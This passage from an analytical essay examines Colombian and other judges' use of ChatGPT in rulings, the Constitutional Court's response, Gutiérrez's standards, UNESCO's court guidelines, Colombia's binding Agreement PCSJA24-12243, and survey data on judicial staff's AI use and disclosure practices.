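Gutiérrez called ChatGPT's answers "determinant" for the decision. He has a good case if he meant that they were part of the official justification, since according to the Constitutional Court, Padilla included them as grounds for the ruling. But the evidence suggests that Padilla would have made the same decision without them. The first-instance judge had already ruled for the child, and Padilla cited a 2016 precedent in which the Constitutional Court ordered both transport and a fee waiver for another autistic boy.

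Daniel Cortés, a citizen who intervened in support of the mother, asked the Court to uphold the result but annul the passages based on ChatGPT. The Court could have done so, but it left the passages in place, including the reference to the wrong statute.

The Italian commentary *La sentenza T-323/2024* notes that the Court took care to establish that Padilla reached his decision before using the chatbot. The Court relied on the order of the ruling's text and on Padilla's testimony. Neither is strong evidence, because judges don't have to write their reasons in the order they thought of them, and Padilla testified after months of public criticism.

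A timestamped record of the ChatGPT conversation would be better evidence, especially alongside saved versions of the draft. It might also explain why the first printed answer referred to Colombian rules when Padilla's question had not mentioned Colombia. ChatGPT may have inferred the country from his vocabulary, or he may have typed something earlier that he did not print. His clerks' testimony and his earlier rulings on similar claims would also help. But even a complete record could not show whether a judge who was leaning one way became certain only after the chatbot gave the same answer.

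The Court's approach also gives a judge who asks a chatbot how to decide an incentive to put his own reasons first in the ruling and the chatbot's answers second, so that the ruling looks like Padilla's. Higher courts can still look at other signs, as the Bogotá tribunal did when it inferred from citations of nonexistent judgments that a judge had in effect delegated a conviction.

### Does a judge with AI support stay in control?

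Gutiérrez and the Court accept AI as an aid as long as a human judge makes the decision. Some legal scholars doubt that this "human in the loop" is much of a safeguard. A judge who receives a finished draft starts from its framing of the dispute and may never think of an argument it leaves out. She might remain in the process mainly to take the blame when the system fails. These scholars would rather give AI separate, well-defined tasks than have it work on the same task as the judge.

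Fundación Karisma and El Veinte made a milder version of this point to the Corte Constitucional. They wrote that careful review reduces but does not remove the threat to a judge's independence, because some biases may stay hidden from the judge too. A judge who does not understand the system may also give its information the wrong weight.

In a court with a large backlog, a language model is attractive because the judge can get a draft without knowing the file well enough to write it herself. Judges have long signed clerks' drafts without anyone concluding that the clerks decide the cases, but that precedent is less reassuring in such a court.

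Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs a ruling drafted with AI or the maker of the program is responsible for its errors. The Colombian Court says the judge remains responsible, and it wants people to have an identifiable person to whom they can take their concerns. The parties then know whom to hold to account, but this doesn't ensure that the judge has examined the draft.

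The same problem arises with uses the Court allows. An AI summary of a 400-page file may omit a witness, and the judge will find out only if she reads the file.

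## When judges may use these tools

Gutiérrez opposes a ban on LLMs in courts, but he sets conditions for when judges may use them. He first published these conditions on Verfassungsblog in February 2023, as a threshold for the tool and four standards for the person using it.

### The threshold and the four standards

Under the threshold, courts should use an AI tool only if it has been tested enough and no more effective, cheaper and more accessible tool is available. Earlier in the same article, the alternative has to be "more effective and safe", with no mention of cost. A clerk who reads a 400-page file to summarise it is probably safer than a chatbot but costs far more, so a judge who uses the chatbot may pass the first version of the test but fails the second. Both versions rule out a chatbot for finding Colombian case law, because the official databases are free and hold only real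 rulings.

Gutiérrez doesn't say how much testing is enough or who should do it. Testing could resemble a 2024 study that Gutiérrez and Peralta cite, in which Arévalo-Robles and Castellanos-Cortés gave three models more than 270 multiple-choice questions from a Colombian university's preparatory exam for law students. The models answered between 43% and 70% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the field of law. Those models are long out of date, so a court would have to repeat the test on the tool it plans to use.

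The four standards apply to judges, clerks and lawyers alike:

- **Informed use:** the user understands how the technology works, acknowledges its limits and risks, and makes sure it is adequate for the task.
- **Transparent use:** the user is open about using the technology in the proceedings.
- **Ethical use:** the user clearly distinguishes which parts of a ruling or filing are AI-generated.
- **Responsible use:** the user rigorously checks the output against reliable sources and explicitly reports having done so.

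A judge meets the "ethical" standard by using quotation marks, so the word means much less here than it usually does. The "responsible" standard is stricter than it looks, because the ruling itself must show that the judge checked the tool's answers. Padilla later testified that he had checked ChatGPT's answers, but in his ruling he only promised to do so, so he would not meet the standard even if his testimony was accurate.

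A judge can also meet all four standards and still fail the threshold. For example, she might ask a chatbot for precedents, look each one up, mark the passages she copies and explain all this in the ruling. She would still fail the threshold because she used a less reliable tool when a better one was free.

The table applies the standards to the four cases from early 2023. Verdicts marked "his" are Gutiérrez's own, and those marked "inferred" follow from his definitions and the facts of the case.

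| Judge | Informed | Transparent | Ethical | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla (Cartagena) | No (his) | Yes (his) | Yes (his) | No (his) |
| Quiñones (Magdalena) | No (his) | Yes (his) | Yes (his) | No (his) |
| Flores García (Lima) | Probably not (inferred) | In part (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | No (his) |
| Rodríguez (Mexico) | Probably not (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, in speech (inferred) | No (his) |

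The last two assessments of responsible use come from a summary of cases in five countries. In the English survey paper, Gutiérrez and Peralta write that the judges used the answers "without checking". The evidence supports only the weaker claim in the Spanish report, that nothing shows the judges checked.

### UNESCO's guidelines

In late 2023 UNESCO surveyed its network of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal professionals, using a questionnaire it had commissioned from Gutiérrez's university. It received answers from 563 people in 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools at work, but only 9% said their organisation had rules or guidelines for using them. About half of the answers came from Latin America and the Caribbean, so the results don't represent courts worldwide.

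Twenty experts contributed to the guidelines that Gutiérrez first drafted, including a judge of Senegal's Supreme Court and a consultant to Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary. UNESCO opened the third draft for comment in 2024, so any particular rule in it may not be Gutiérrez's.

The draft lists tasks that suit an LLM, provided the user always verifies the output. These are summarising, translating, correcting grammar, changing the tone of a text, drafting basic documents and emails, and exploring a topic. The draft considers general-purpose LLMs unsuitable for legal analysis, for mathematics and as a source of information, though its view on mathematics is out of date. For research, a chatbot may help users locate material they already know and can evaluate, but it is a poor way to find information they cannot assess independently.

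In the Colombian cases, Quiñones's use of a chatbot looks riskier than Padilla's under this rule, even though her questions never touched the merits. Padilla asked about case law he already knew, so he could have recognised a wrong answer (although he missed the wrong statute). Quiñones asked how to verify the identity behind an avatar, which was apparently new to her. A drawback of the rule is that it discourages judges from using a chatbot on the subjects they know least about, where they would most like help.

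Three of the draft's conditions go beyond the four standards. Judges must not enter personal or confidential data into external chatbots, and should treat anything they type into a public one as published. They must not rely entirely on AI to decide the merits of a case or procedural questions that may affect human rights. The parties must have an adequate opportunity to contest a decision that AI supported, with basic information about how the system works, what inputs the judge gave it and how the judge used its output.

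The draft also moves much of the burden from individual judges to courts. In 2023 each judge had to work out whether a tool was fit for use. Under the draft, courts assess a system's likely effects on rights before adopting it, consult the people it may affect, publish what they use, and suspend a system that seems to be doing harm. This is more realistic, since few judges could test a language model properly alongside their casework. The draft also replaces the last-resort rule of 2023 with a milder test of whether using AI for the task is necessary, proportionate and suitable.

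The draft requires judges to verify the output but omits the 2023 standards' requirement that they report having done so. Without such a report, the losing party cannot tell whether a passage was checked.

UNESCO published its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) in December 2025, having planned to release the final text in November 2024. Their stated aim is for AI to strengthen "human-led justice". They contain 15 principles, up from 13 in the draft, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The basic design seems to have stayed the same. The guidelines still make separate recommendations for judicial organisations and for individual judges, and the draft covered all the topics listed in the CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, such as human oversight,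 transparency, auditability and information security.

### Colombia's binding rules

UNESCO's guidelines are advisory, but Colombia's judges must follow binding rules that the Superior Council adopted on 16 December 2024 as Agreement PCSJA24-12243, after the Constitutional Court ordered it to issue guidelines. The Council worked on the rules with UNESCO, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian overview of court guidelines. The Agreement covers judges and court staff in every jurisdiction but not the lawyers who appear before them.

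Article 8 tells staff to avoid general or commercial AI chatbots "in their free versions". Gutiérrez and Peralta read this as a prohibition, though "avoid" is a weaker word. The reason is confidentiality. Most companies that offer free chatbots say in their terms that they may train future models on what users type, and some reserve the right to share it with third parties. A clerk who pastes in a witness statement therefore loses control over who can read it.

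Price is only a rough guide to this risk, because providers may also train on paying subscribers' prompts. UNESCO's draft addresses the risk more directly. It would have courts prohibit or restrict any tool, free or paid, whose terms allow training on prompts or give third parties access to them. But price is easier to check, since a clerk can quickly see whether a tool is free and few clerks will read the terms.

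Article 10 deals with disclosure and goes well beyond the 2023 standard of transparent use. Staff must expressly report that they used generative AI to support their work, especially where it affects a substantive decision. They must then record:

- the tool, the model and the company that provides it;
- the date of use, and that they read, understood and accepted the terms;
- the purpose, how they used the tool, and the prompts;
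- where any AI-generated text appears, set off by quotation marks, italics or similar.

They can put this in the ruling, a footnote or an annex. Under this article, the Lima judge's footnote, a link that only he could open, would not have been enough. But like UNESCO's draft, the article does not require a statement that anyone checked the output.

### What three surveys show about training

In 2024, before the Agreement existed, Colombian judges and court staff answered three surveys about how they used AI. Gutiérrez and Peralta ran two of them, at the start and end of a 50-hour course that their university taught with the Superior Council. The course covered how AI works, its uses in courts, its legal and ethical limits, and good practice. About 1,400 people enrolled, almost 4% of the country's judicial staff. The Council ran the third survey itself in July.

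| Survey | Answers | Used AI at work | Free version, among those who reported how they got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of course | 1,391 | 34% | 79% |
| End of course | 824 | 56% | 85% |
| Superior Council | 3,152 | 29% | 42% |

Use of generative AI rose from 26% to 44% during the course. Gutiérrez and Peralta take this as a sign that a lack of basic training had kept people from trying the tools.

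The course also stressed that chatbots are unreliable, but among those who said what they used chatbots for, the share who searched for case law with them was 59% both at the start and at the end. The share who searched for legislation rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that the judiciary "cannot rely on a single type of action" such as training and must combine it with technical and regulatory measures.

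The figures on case law support this less strongly than they seem to. The two groups were not the same people, since many at the end had only just begun to use chatbots, and the researchers could not match anyone's two answers. Searching for a ruling with a chatbot is also fairly harmless if the user then opens the ruling in the official database. The share who said they verified and corrected the output before using it rose from 43% to 54%, and the share who used it without checking fell from 3.6% to 1.3%.

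The figures on free versions are better evidence. Among respondents who saw risks in chatbots, the share who named confidentiality or personal data rose from 76% to 82% over the course, yet free versions were, if anything, more common at the end. These people apparently knew the danger and used the free tools anyway. A likely reason is that they had nothing else, since 61% named difficulty of access among the main barriers to using AI, and training on confidentiality doesn't give staff a secure chatbot. The Council's lower figure of 42% fits this explanation, because 31% of its respondents had a licence from the judiciary. But staff may also have answered more carefully because the Council manages them.

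All three samples were self-selected. The people who signed up for a 50-hour course were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and only 58% of them answered the final survey. There was no control group, so some of the rise in use may have happened without the course, since chatbots were spreading widely at the time.

The answers about verification are also self-reported, and Padilla's sworn statement that he had checked shows how unreliable such claims can be. Some respondents may define checking loosely. In the course surveys, about one in six chatbot users said they used the chatbot itself to check whether information was accurate and reliable.

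By the end of the course, 88% of respondents wanted binding rules on chatbots for judges and court staff, up from 75%. Two thirds said the lack of guidelines was a barrier to using AI, perhaps because clerks who aren't sure what they may do prefer to do nothing.

### Should judges experiment?

In a World Bank post, Philip Mc Grath calls for more experiments by judges, beginning with small claims. His proposal raises a real problem for Gutiérrez's threshold. If judges may use only tools that have been tested enough, and the most informative test is use by judges, no tool can qualify.

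Gutiérrez argued in 2023 that officials may innovate but should keep experimental tools out of certain state activities. A court can do both by experimenting on closed cases. For example, it could take 200 small claims that it closed last year, have a chatbot draft the reasons, and ask judges who don't know the outcomes to look for errors. Nobody's money would depend on the result, and the court would learn more than it could from one published ruling, including how long the checking takes.

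Mc Grath could reply that judges behave differently when the decision counts, so a test on closed files would miss over-reliance. That is probably true, and at some point a court has to try the tool on real disputes. By then it will know the tool's error rate from the closed files and can tell the parties. Padilla's family and insurer had no such warning, and even a small claim may be a month's income to the person bringing it. Courts are already experimenting. The Council's survey counted 32 AI projects that Colombian courts had developed themselves.

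Mc Grath has a good objection to a strict reading of the threshold, but it doesn't apply to the four standards. He praised judges for publishing their prompts, which the standards of transparent and ethical use encourage.

### When a ruling contains no AI text

A former staff member of Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court for crimes committed during the country's armed conflict, has said that he used AI as a sparring partner and wrote every sentence himself. This way of working is harder to fit into the conditions.

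Two of the four standards barely apply here. There is no AI-generated passage to mark, and if the chatbot only raised objections to the judge's reasoning, there may be no retrieved information to check. Gutiérrez wrote the standards after two judges had pasted chatbot answers into their decisions, and they fit that practice best. But most people in the surveys don't describe working that way. At the start of the course, 53% of chatbot users said they used the output to understand or learn something and then wrote their own text, and 45% said so at the end. Fewer said they tested their own ideas on a chatbot, about 10% of chatbot users in the first course survey and about 15% in the Council's survey.

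Asking an LLM to challenge a judge's own view is in some ways its best use in a court. The judge has to form a view before she can defend it, and the chatbot's false statements are less likely to reach the ruling if she writes it herself. The chatbot can still affect the outcome. Suppose a judge intends to award damages, asks a chatbot for the strongest argument against this, finds the argument convincing and dismisses the claim. The claimant would have won without the chatbot, even though the judge wrote the whole ruling herself.

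Debating a case with an LLM also puts confidentiality at more risk than having it correct the grammar of a single paragraph. Useful counterarguments depend on the facts, so the judge is tempted to type in the whole dispute.

The rules differ on what the judge in the example must disclose. The 2023 standard of transparent use covers any use in the proceedings, with or without AI text. UNESCO's draft rule on generative AI requires disclosure when a judge uses the tool to draft text or uses it explicitly in a hearing, which leaves out sparring. The draft's general transparency rule seems to include sparring, because it calls for meaningful information on when a judge uses AI and how this could affect people. In Paraguay, judges must disclose AI tools that influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*, so she would have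 to disclose her use there. Article 10 of the Colombian Agreement requires the most disclosure, because it covers support for any official task and includes the prompts.

Gutiérrez and Peralta acknowledge that Colombian judges and staff are still unsure which uses to declare, when and where, and they call for discussion of future adjustments. There are good reasons to narrow the duty to declare. If judges declare even punctuation fixes, parties will stop reading the declarations. Judges also talk cases through with clerks and colleagues without reporting it, and disclosing every prompt would expose tentative views that courts normally keep private.

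A workable test for disclosure is whether the exchange with the chatbot could have changed the outcome or the reasons. A judge would not need to mention that a chatbot fixed her punctuation. If she asked it to criticize her draft, she would say so in a sentence, name the tool and keep the conversation in case a party or a higher court has grounds to ask for it. UNESCO's draft already takes a similar approach, requiring disclosure before use and an explanation afterwards if a question of responsibility arises.

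Any such rule relies on honesty. Gutiérrez and Peralta note that no tool reliably detects AI-generated text, so a judge cannot tell whether a clerk's draft contains any unless the clerk says so. Sparring is even harder to detect because it leaves no such text in the draft.
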